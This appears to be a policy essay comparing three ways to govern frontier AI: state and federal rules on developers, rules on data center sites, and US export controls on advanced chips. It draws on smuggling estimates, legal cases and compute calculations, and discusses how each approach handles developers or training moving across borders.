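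The problem could grow as more states pass laws. CSIS mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and a future legislature might require a safety test that another state considers inadequate or even dangerous. Fifty audits of the same developer would be wasteful even if they were all identical. Illinois and California have at least prevented this locally by barring their cities from making their own frontier AI rules.

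Companies might also challenge the laws under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts derive from Congress's power over trade between states. It prevents a state from burdening that trade too heavily. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argued that California and New York were considering bills whose costs to other states would far exceed the local benefits. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's law, unlike California's, requires a link to the state, which could help protect it.

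That omission may matter less than it seems. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A frontier developer with thousands of employees in San Francisco would have a weaker argument than an out-of-state pig farmer that California lacked the authority to regulate it. A foreign developer with no office in the state would have a better argument.

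Congress could settle the matter by overriding the state laws. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that two attempts had failed by the time the White House published its own framework for doing so in March 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). States could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, large developers would have to address catastrophic risks and disclose them to the public. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

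Senator Maria Cantwell offered her own framework. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* that any federal law should replace the state rules rather than add a fifty-first set. This is a reasonable point about cost, but the merits of a single standard depend on what it contains and who enforces it. If Congress overrode the state laws and the federal agency then did nothing, frontier developers would have fewer duties than they have now.

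No override of state AI laws had become law by late November, and the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency could erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects more support for strict regulation, but any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but doesn't expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws.

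The states have prepared for a federal standard. California and New York let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following federal rules that are at least as strict and that the state has approved. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if the standard also required independent audits. Congress could therefore give developers much of the simplicity they want without overriding state laws, if it passed rules strict enough for the states to accept.

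## The case for governing the supply of chips

All frontier developers need chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. Dozens of countries host AI data centers, but one Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Some compute governance researchers would therefore apply the rules before the chips reach any data center. A government that can stop a sale doesn't have to find the buyer's building later or persuade another country to let inspectors in.

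The main drawback is that a chip seller doesn't know which models its customers will train. Controls on supply can determine who gets computing power and how much, but they do little to limit what a lawful buyer does with it.

### The chain, firm by firm

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. It sends its designs to TSMC, which uses machines from ASML to print the circuits in layers on silicon discs. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. The finished processor goes into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to avoid leaving it idle.

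| Step | Leading firm | Head office | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Santa Clara, California | AMD, Huawei, and Google and Amazon with chips of their own |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Veldhoven, Netherlands | None for extreme ultraviolet; Nikon and Canon for older methods |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Hsinchu, Taiwan | Samsung, Intel, and SMIC in China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | Icheon, South Korea | Samsung, Micron, and CXMT in China |

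Design is becoming the least concentrated step. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which co-develops Google's chips, shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. A rule that covered only Nvidia would miss those chips. But TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a rule on fabrication would cover all three.

### Why the chain runs through these places

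Balland and colleagues would expect work this complex to gather in large cities. Nvidia fits that pattern, since Santa Clara is in the Bay Area, but the other firms fit it poorly. ASML is based in Veldhoven, which has about 45,000 people, and Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's best machines in Oberkochen, a German town of about 8,000.

Complexity better explains why there are so few of these firms. ASML and its suppliers worked on extreme ultraviolet lithography for about two decades before chipmakers used it in mass production, and much of what they learned is tacit knowledge that a newcomer can't buy. A leading factory also costs tens of billions of dollars, so only a company with a huge volume of orders can earn the money back.

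The chip industry's locations owe much to history and subsidies. ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture of Philips, the electronics company from neighboring Eindhoven. If Philips had been in Rotterdam, ASML's lithography machines might well be made there. Taiwan's government had licensed American chip technology and built a science park in Hsinchu before TSMC opened in 1987. It then provided nearly half of TSMC's capital. South Korea's government steered cheap loans to the industrial groups that began making memory chips.

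The case for controlling chips doesn't depend on whether complex work needs a big city. But governments created some of the bottlenecks in the chip supply with public money, and other governments can try to build chip production the same way. The United States has subsidized TSMC's factories in Arizona, and China has spent heavily on its own chipmakers.

### How a rule follows a chip across borders

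US export controls start with a description of the product. For AI chips the most important number is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Exporting a data center chip to China requires a Commerce Department license if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,400.

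Export controls would achieve little if they applied only to shipments from the United States, because TSMC could send chips straight from Taiwan to Shanghai. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States therefore also claims authority over products made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach to more chipmaking products. The same package put controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains, so a South Korean company may need American permission to sell it to a Chinese one.

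The restriction also stays with the chip after the first sale. Someone in Malaysia who resells a controlled chip to a buyer in China needs a license, even if the chip has never been in the United States. The American rules apply to TSMC even though it is a Taiwanese company operating in Taiwan, and they work mostly because TSMC can't do without American equipment and customers. Allies still matter, particularly the Dutch government, which has never let ASML sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

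A buyer can try to avoid these controls by hiding who it is. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known recent case. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that its ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity in November 2023, three weeks after the United States banned sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and only a few million dollars in cash. It later secured a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, and suppliers shipped it chips without a license because on paper it wasn't Chinese.

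Chip factories face a similar problem when a customer orders chips for someone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they have good grounds to think otherwise.

### What China may buy at the end of 2026

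American policy has changed direction several times since the first ban on exporting advanced chips to China in October 2022. In April 2025 the government blocked the H20 as well, then allowed it again in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. That December the Trump administration said it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now review applications to export such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule also requires sellers to screen their customers and caps China's purchases at half the volume sold to American customers.

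Few H200s seem to have arrived in China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates about 40,000, and Nvidia has since stopped selling them there. Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, still cannot be sold there.

For years Chinese companies could avoid the ban by renting. As long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was Chinese, a firm in Beijing could generally use a data center in Malaysia full of chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to provide chips for any data center that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is:

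12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At half their rated speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so they would be of little use to a frontier developer. Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce may penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

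Congress is close to going further. In July lawmakers moved to add three bills to the annual defense authorization act, and China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last senator whose approval was needed gave it on December 3.

| Bill | What it would do |
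|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allies 150 days to adopt matching rules |

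None of these bills was law by December 5. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than half a century, so the bills have a good chance, and McGuire expects them to pass by the end of the year. But Congress dropped a similar measure from the previous year's act after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. A statute would be harder to reverse than the present bans on chip sales, which are regulations that an administration can loosen as quickly as this one did for the H200.

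### Chips that report their location

"Any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged," said Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills. A tag of this kind wouldn't need a satellite receiver, which would work badly inside a data center anyway. A trusted server could send the chip a question that only that chip can answer, because it holds a secret key, and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel at a known speed, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

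(10,000 microseconds ÷ 2) ÷ 5 microseconds per kilometer = 1,000 kilometers.

With a server in Singapore, that would rule out Guangzhou, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. A smuggler could delay the reply but couldn't make the signal travel faster, so they would have to extract the key from the chip to cheat. If a chip didn't respond at all, the regulator would know that it was missing or unplugged, but not where it was. The location also wouldn't reveal who was renting the chip.

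Nvidia has started something similar without waiting for a law. Dille (2026) reported the plan on November 30 in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*. Faisal says it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. Software can cover chips that customers already have, but smugglers have good reason not to run it. Some honest buyers may also dislike having a foreign company monitor their machines. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and the company denied there were any.

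### How many chips have leaked

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) has the best public estimate of chip smuggling. It finds that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling to China. For the first, its researchers added up the diverted chips alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. The last adjustment is the largest and least certain. Their median guess was that authorities and journalists had detected a quarter of the trade, with a range from 10 to 80 percent.

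The second estimate starts from the black market inside China, where reporters had found dozens of sellers. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each generally selling 204 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for smugglers who bypass the market.

| Method | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
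| Diverted chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between the two methods is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the ranges are so wide that disagreement would have been surprising, and some cases appear in both. Two companies account for almost 90 percent of the alleged diversions. One of them, Megaspeed, denies smuggling. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, but Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them. Without Megaspeed, alleged diversions would total about 170,000.

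Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the largest smuggling case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that import and export figures never match exactly and that these records include ordinary servers. But it calculates an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia, far too high for ordinary servers. It estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the efficiency of Colossus 1, that would be over a million H100-equivalents, toward the top of Epoch AI's range, though the estimate may include chips smuggled in 2026.

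Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December that smugglers were getting the company's chips into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they delivered 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than 16 times the computing power of the legal H200 sales but only about 3 percent of the world total. Chinese buyers often paid one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The export controls fail to stop a lot of smuggling, but China would almost certainly have bought far more chips without them.

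### Old chips, rented chips and Huawei

Supply controls act mainly on new chips. Nobody can recall the ones China already has, and H100s have no mechanism that disables them when the law changes. This limitation matters less because the world's stock is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, a country that has 10 percent of the world's AI compute today and gets no more will have 1.6 percent in two years. It could still train models as good as today's, and better ones as algorithms improve.

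Renting was a bigger gap until November. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably made up almost half the compute available to Chinese companies. The new rule should reduce the rented share, but it also has gaps. It adds up the computing power of data centers that share work over a network, so a developer might rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies and use a method like DiLoCo to train across them. The controls also don't stop companies from selling chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues say a Chinese company can legally build a data center there and use it from abroad.

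Washington arguably should have left some chip rentals unregulated. Heim and Egan (2023) told the Commerce Department in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that rules on rented compute can be more flexible and precise than rules on physical chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer who turns out to be working for the Chinese military, but a chip already in Shenzhen can't be recovered. This works only if the cloud company is willing to check its customers, which is a lot to assume of a company like Megaspeed. Licensing large deployments, as the new rule does, seems a fair compromise if officials actually grant licenses to cloud companies they trust.

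Huawei is China's main substitute for Nvidia, but so far a poor one, with less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output of AI compute in 2026. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Without foreign memory, its output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, mostly because Nvidia is growing so quickly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

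Opponents of export controls reply that the bans give Huawei customers it would not otherwise have won, and the money to improve. They may be right in the long run. Taiwan had no leading chipmaker in 1987 either, and it got one through patient public investment. But Huawei's shortage of memory suggests that controls on memory and chipmaking machines are also slowing the production of Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's chips. If China learns to make both memory and the machines in quantity, the United States and its allies will lose most of their power over China's supply of compute, and restricting Nvidia's sales will not restore it.

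## What each approach reaches, and what happens when developers or machines move

Chip controls would lose most of their force if chip production moved to China. Rules on data centers have a similar weakness because companies can build new ones elsewhere, and the largest data centers of 2031 will probably be ones that nobody has started building. California's rules on developers could miss a new developer in another country. A comparison of the three approaches should therefore cover how each would handle these changes, as well as what it reaches today.

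### One developer and six data centers

Anthropic is a useful test case because its offices are so far from its machines. Epoch AI lists the company as a user of six large data centers, none of them in California:

| Place | What Anthropic has there | H100-equivalents | What the state or city could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, California | Head office | None known | Demand risk and incident reports, and sue |
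| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon's chips | 818,000 | Inspect the building, set conditions on permits |
| Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceX's chips at two sites | 276,000 at Colossus 1, plus an unknown share of Colossus 2 | The same |
| Madison County, Mississippi | Amazon's chips at two sites | 380,000 in June 2026 | The same |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Chips of the cloud company Fluidstack, which the Emirati company G42 also uses | 110,000 in June 2026 | The same, and demand safety reports from January 2027 |

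If California relied on its territory alone, it couldn't count any of these chips, check how much power they use or have them switched off. Its law on frontier developers reaches further, since Anthropic must report the risks of a model to California even if it trained the model in Indiana. But to check a report it suspected was false, California would need Amazon's records or Indiana's help. Amazon is based in Seattle, so a California court might not be able to order it to disconnect machines in Indiana.

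Indiana has the opposite problem. With a suitable law, its inspectors could enter the building at New Carlisle and count the chips, but the test results and the people who understand them would still be nearly 2,000 miles away.

New York is the only state with both a site and a frontier AI law. Having both adds little for Claude models that New Yorkers already use, but it could matter for a model that Anthropic doesn't release. If Anthropic trained such a model even partly at Lake Mariner, New York could ask about it.

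None of these states would see all of Anthropic's computing either. Of the compute at the four sites that Epoch AI lists for Anthropic alone, about 55 percent is in Indiana, 26 percent in Mississippi and 19 percent in Tennessee. These shares are rough because the figures come from different months and Anthropic also rents chips from Google in places that Epoch AI doesn't identify.

The federal government has authority over every place in the table. The European Union can regulate Anthropic because the company sells there. The United Arab Emirates could give orders to G42 but could not send inspectors to Lake Mariner. Export controls are almost irrelevant to these six sites because the chips are already in the country where Anthropic uses them.

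### How much compute the United States could reach

For the world as a whole, a rough estimate starts with the 72 percent of AI compute that has gone to the United States since 2022, according to Epoch AI. About 18 percent has gone to countries other than the United States and China. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 48 percent of foreign data center projects by value. Together these figures give:

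0.72 + (0.48 × 0.18) ≈ 0.81

This is one point lower than the earlier estimate of 82 percent, which used the American share of projects with AI uses. The choice of share makes little difference because it affects only 18 percent of the total. The result would rise to about 87 percent if every project with no known operator were American, and fall to 72 percent if foreign governments stopped American operators from obeying the US government.

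The two sources aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI's figure measures computing power and runs into 2026, while Richardson and colleagues' measures investment and is two years older. Their 48 percent also covers everything outside the United States, including some projects in China, so it is probably a little low for countries other than those two.

Other measures of the American share are similar. Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China 15 percent. The American share may be rising. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) cites Epoch AI as finding that the United States accounted for 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. According to the same report, China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because so many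 of its chips are weak.

An estimate for all AI compute could still be misleading about frontier models, because frontier developers use less than half of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's June table lists only one foreign site for OpenAI, Stargate UAE, and none for Anthropic, so American reach over those two companies is nearly complete. The formula would count Stargate UAE as out of reach because G42 owns it, but the United States could still give orders to OpenAI or refuse to license more chips for the site.

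Controls on chip supply reach new chips, so their coverage depends on how quickly the world's stock grows. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in the next twelve months will make up 60 percent of all AI compute a year from now:

1 − (1 ÷ 2.5) = 0.6

After two years the share would be 84 percent. The United States and its main chipmaking allies could therefore attach conditions to most of the world's compute fairly soon, if they agreed on the conditions and buyers had no other supplier. A government could reach that much compute through inspections only if it persuaded dozens of others to open their data centers.

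### Whether researchers leave when a state costs them more

Most of the evidence on movement is about taxes. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, studied "star scientists," the 5 percent of inventors with the most patents over the previous ten years. Patent applications give an inventor's home state, so they could see who moved each year. They counted moves between every pair of states from 1977 to 2010, then checked whether the flow from one state to another changed after the tax difference between them did. A permanent attraction like California's weather can't explain a change in that flow.

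When after-tax income in one state rose by 1 percent relative to another, the net flow of star scientists toward it rose by 1.8 percent in the long run. The equivalent figure was 1.9 for corporate income tax and −1.7 for investment tax credits, which have the opposite sign because they attract firms while taxes repel them.

The effects on the flow of people are large, but few scientists move in any year. The same 1 percent gain in after-tax income increases the number of star scientists in a state by about 0.4 percent a year. Moretti and Wilson estimate that when New York cut its top rate from 7.5 to 6.85 percent in 2006, it gained about three star scientists a year. Over ten years that would add 30 people, or 2.6 percent.

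Two of Moretti and Wilson's checks make it more likely that taxes caused the moves. Corporate taxes affected scientists who worked for companies but not those at universities. They also had no effect in states that tax a company only on its sales there, where employing more scientists wouldn't raise its tax bill. These checks can't entirely rule out other causes, such as a state becoming friendlier to business in several ways at once.

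Companies with laboratories in several states also moved some of their research to states with lower corporate taxes. This kind of partial move may be the more realistic danger for California, since a developer could hire its next few hundred researchers in another state without announcing that it was leaving.

Yet California kept its scientists despite some of the highest taxes in the country. In 2010, its average income tax rate for someone at the 99th percentile of income was 8.1 percent, while Texas and Washington had no income tax. Moretti and Wilson attribute the state's appeal partly to city clusters such as Silicon Valley. Across states, they found only a limited relationship between taxes and the number of star scientists.

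A safety law like California's costs far less than these taxes. The maximum fine for one violation, divided among 5,000 researchers, is $200 each, or about 0.1 percent of the Bay Area's average tech wage. By Moretti and Wilson's estimates, hardly anyone would leave over that. But we can't predict from tax data how a developer would respond to a law that delayed its best model by six months.

### Threats to leave, and what followed

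SFist (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" option while the state's attorney general was examining the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. According to Outlook Business, executives feared losing about $19 billion in investment if the restructuring failed. OpenAI said it had no active plan to move.

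The restructuring went ahead the next month. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI pledged to remain in the state. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the attorney general that it would also expand there, and Asianet Newsable says this assurance helped win approval. Leaving might not have helped OpenAI much, because Delaware's attorney general was examining the plan too. The case is still a little worrying for company rules, because California was supposed to be judging whether the restructuring served the public, and whether OpenAI stayed in the state became part of the deal.

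The next test was California's Proposition 40, which would have charged billionaires a one-time tax of 5 percent on most of their wealth, including company shares (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). On a fortune of $100 billion, the tax would have been $5 billion, or 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of the state's frontier AI law.

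Some founders did leave California. *As Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the ultra-rich flee California* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Google's two founders were among them, while Palmer Luckey of the defense company Anduril opposed the tax but stayed. Mark Zuckerberg considered leaving, then reached a deal with Meta involving non-voting shares that could cover his tax bill, according to *Meta agrees to let Mark Zuckerberg remain in California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Voters rejected the tax in November. CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one and that the union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028.

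Google and Meta kept their head offices in California throughout. The tax would have applied to individuals, so a founder could avoid it by changing homes without moving thousands of researchers. For AI governance, where a company develops its models matters much more than where its shareholders live.

Neither episode involved a frontier developer leaving because of a safety law. California's law took effect only in January 2026, so the absence of departures is mildly reassuring at best.

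Data center projects face much stronger resistance, but it is hard to find out where they go afterwards. Data Center Watch links to press reports that local opposition has disrupted $68 billion of American projects. That total could include projects that moved to another county, were delayed, or will never be built.

Some towns evidently expect developers who approach their neighbors to come to them next. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium after developers had approached nearby communities, although none had made a proposal in Harpersville.

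Colossus 2, with its gas turbines in Mississippi, is still the clearest example of a project using a border, though the motive is uncertain. Companies are freest to move before construction begins. Once SpaceX had installed hundreds of thousands of chips in Memphis, it could not easily move them whenever a council changed its position.

### Three ways the map could change

Each approach depends on something staying put, so each does badly in a different future:

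| What changes | Site rules | Company rules | Chip supply rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers stay, machines spread abroad | Weaken for the United States, become useful to new host countries | Hold | Hold, and apply to more of the machines |
| New developers arise elsewhere | Hold where the host has rules | Weaken for today's home governments | Hold until the newcomers have another source of chips |
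| Training spreads over many sites | Weaken unless someone adds up the sites | Hold | Hold for large sites |

The spread of machines abroad is already part of companies' plans. On the Federal Reserve staff's figures, which leave out China, the American share of computing capacity would fall from 83 percent in 2025 to 54 percent in 2030. If American companies also operated 48 percent of the capacity abroad, the United States could claim authority over these shares:

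- in 2025, 0.83 + (0.48 × 0.17) ≈ 0.91;
- in 2030, 0.54 + (0.48 × 0.46) ≈ 0.76.

Counting operators as well as territory would cut the American loss from 29 percentage points to about 15. The plans for 2030 are unreliable, but the general point doesn't depend on them. Anthropic would have to answer California's questions about a model no matter where it was trained. Export controls have almost no effect on New Carlisle, but they would apply to every new chip for a site in Malaysia or the Gulf.

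California and Washington would find it harder to regulate new developers in other countries. These developers might have no American office, and the heavier duties in the state laws wouldn't apply until they had $500 million in revenue. The European Union could still regulate those that sold models there. American cloud companies could refuse to rent them machines, and the United States could refuse to license chip exports to them.

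DeepSeek built R1 while US chip controls were in force, which suggests that such refusals have limits, although more chips would presumably have helped. The new developer's own government would have the most direct authority, and an early agreement with that government would probably be more useful than a late attempt to cut off supplies.

Dividing training among several campuses mainly defeats rules that look at one building at a time. Suppose a developer split a run of 10²⁶ operations evenly over the 23 sites in Epoch AI's imagined network:

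10²⁶ ÷ 23 ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations per site.

Each site would be below even the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ if an inspector measured it alone. The company would still know it was training one very large model, so a rule on the developer would work as before.

Training by thousands of volunteers would be harder to govern under every approach. There might be no developer to regulate, and each machine could be too small to register. Controls on data center chips would miss ordinary gaming computers. However, volunteer networks remain far from the frontier.

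These changes can also happen together. A Chinese developer that trained on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia would already be beyond American rules on sites, operators and chip supply. The United States could then regulate the developer only if it sold its models there, and would have to negotiate with Beijing for anything else.

### Rules that can survive a move

A threshold is harder to avoid if it counts a developer's whole training run, wherever the chips are. The American state laws and the EU's AI Act already define their thresholds this way. The total is hard to check when a developer rents chips from several operators.

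Suppose a developer rents 60,000 H100s from one company and 40,000 from another, and uses them all for 30 days at 30 percent of their rated speed. The computation is:

- at the larger site, 60,000 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.3 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations;
- at the smaller site, about 6.2 × 10²⁵;
- together, about 1.5 × 10²⁶.

Neither operator would see a run above 10²⁶ operations, but a regulator with both sets of records would. If the developer had reported 9 × 10²⁵, the regulator could ask about the discrepancy. This check is possible because most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. Google does own its chips, so the regulator would want a second source, such as electricity bills or an inspection.

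The US chip rule of November 2026 begins to count chips across sites. Its limit of about 760 H100s for Chinese-headquartered customers covers linked data centers as well as single ones. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies if a data center begins serving such customers after its chips arrive. The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around export restrictions.

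But a limit that depends on whether sites are linked gives companies a reason to unlink them. Morrison Foerster already suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. A limit on each customer's total compute across all suppliers would be harder to avoid, though someone would have to collect the figures.

A rule can also treat the same chips differently depending on who runs them. Under the November rule's exemption for buyers with American headquarters, the exporter only has to report the sale. The United States gives up some control over the chips because it has authority over the buyer. This saves paperwork but favors American cloud companies over local ones, which host governments may resent.

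When a data center and its developer are based in different countries, the two governments need an agreement before the machines start. Stargate UAE is the obvious place for one, because if it reaches the projected 2 million H100-equivalents, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 14 hours at half its rated speed. That is far too little time for diplomats to settle who may inspect it. The agreement would need to specify who can enter the building, which government receives the operator's records and whether either government can stop a run on its own. Emirati inspectors could then count the chips while American officials questioned OpenAI in San Francisco, and each could check the other's findings.

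One precedent is the agreement, based on the CLOUD Act, that lets British and American criminal investigators order data directly from companies in each other's country. An agreement about compute would be harder to reach, because many governments build data centers at home to depend less on foreigners. In exchange for letting American officials in, a host country could reasonably ask for a dependable supply of chips and a say in how OpenAI uses the site.

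Governments could also control the model itself when a developer copies it to a foreign data center. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export control category for the weights of certain advanced models, but the November rule removed it. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, so it may have other powers to control models, but officials haven't explained what they are, which makes it hard for host countries to plan.

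### The cost of overlapping rules

One objection is that a developer would have to answer the same questions many times. By January 2027 Anthropic will have duties under three state laws and the EU's AI Act, mostly about the same risks. If site and chip rules are added, Amazon and the chip suppliers will also have to report on their customers. Each agency would also hold sensitive details about where the machines are and how a developer protects its models, which would give spies more places to look for them.

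The United States has already dropped one broad scheme, partly for reasons like these. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and American allies protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Much of the repetition is avoidable. A developer could write one safety report for all governments, and operators could send one set of chip records to an agency that shares them. California and New York already let developers substitute federal reports for state ones in some cases. Shared reporting doesn't help when governments give conflicting orders, for example if the host government demands access to a model that the home government has forbidden the developer to share. Only an agreement between the two governments can resolve such a conflict.

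For companies the size of Anthropic or Amazon, the extra reports would cost very little compared with the machines. Smaller companies have more reason to complain. A cloud company with 800 H100s and one Chinese customer exceeds the November rule's limit, although it has far too few chips to interest a frontier developer. It must find out who ultimately owns its customer, and its supplier may need a license. Governments that want several overlapping checks on frontier training could spare such companies most of the work by applying the full set only to customers with tens of thousands of chips.
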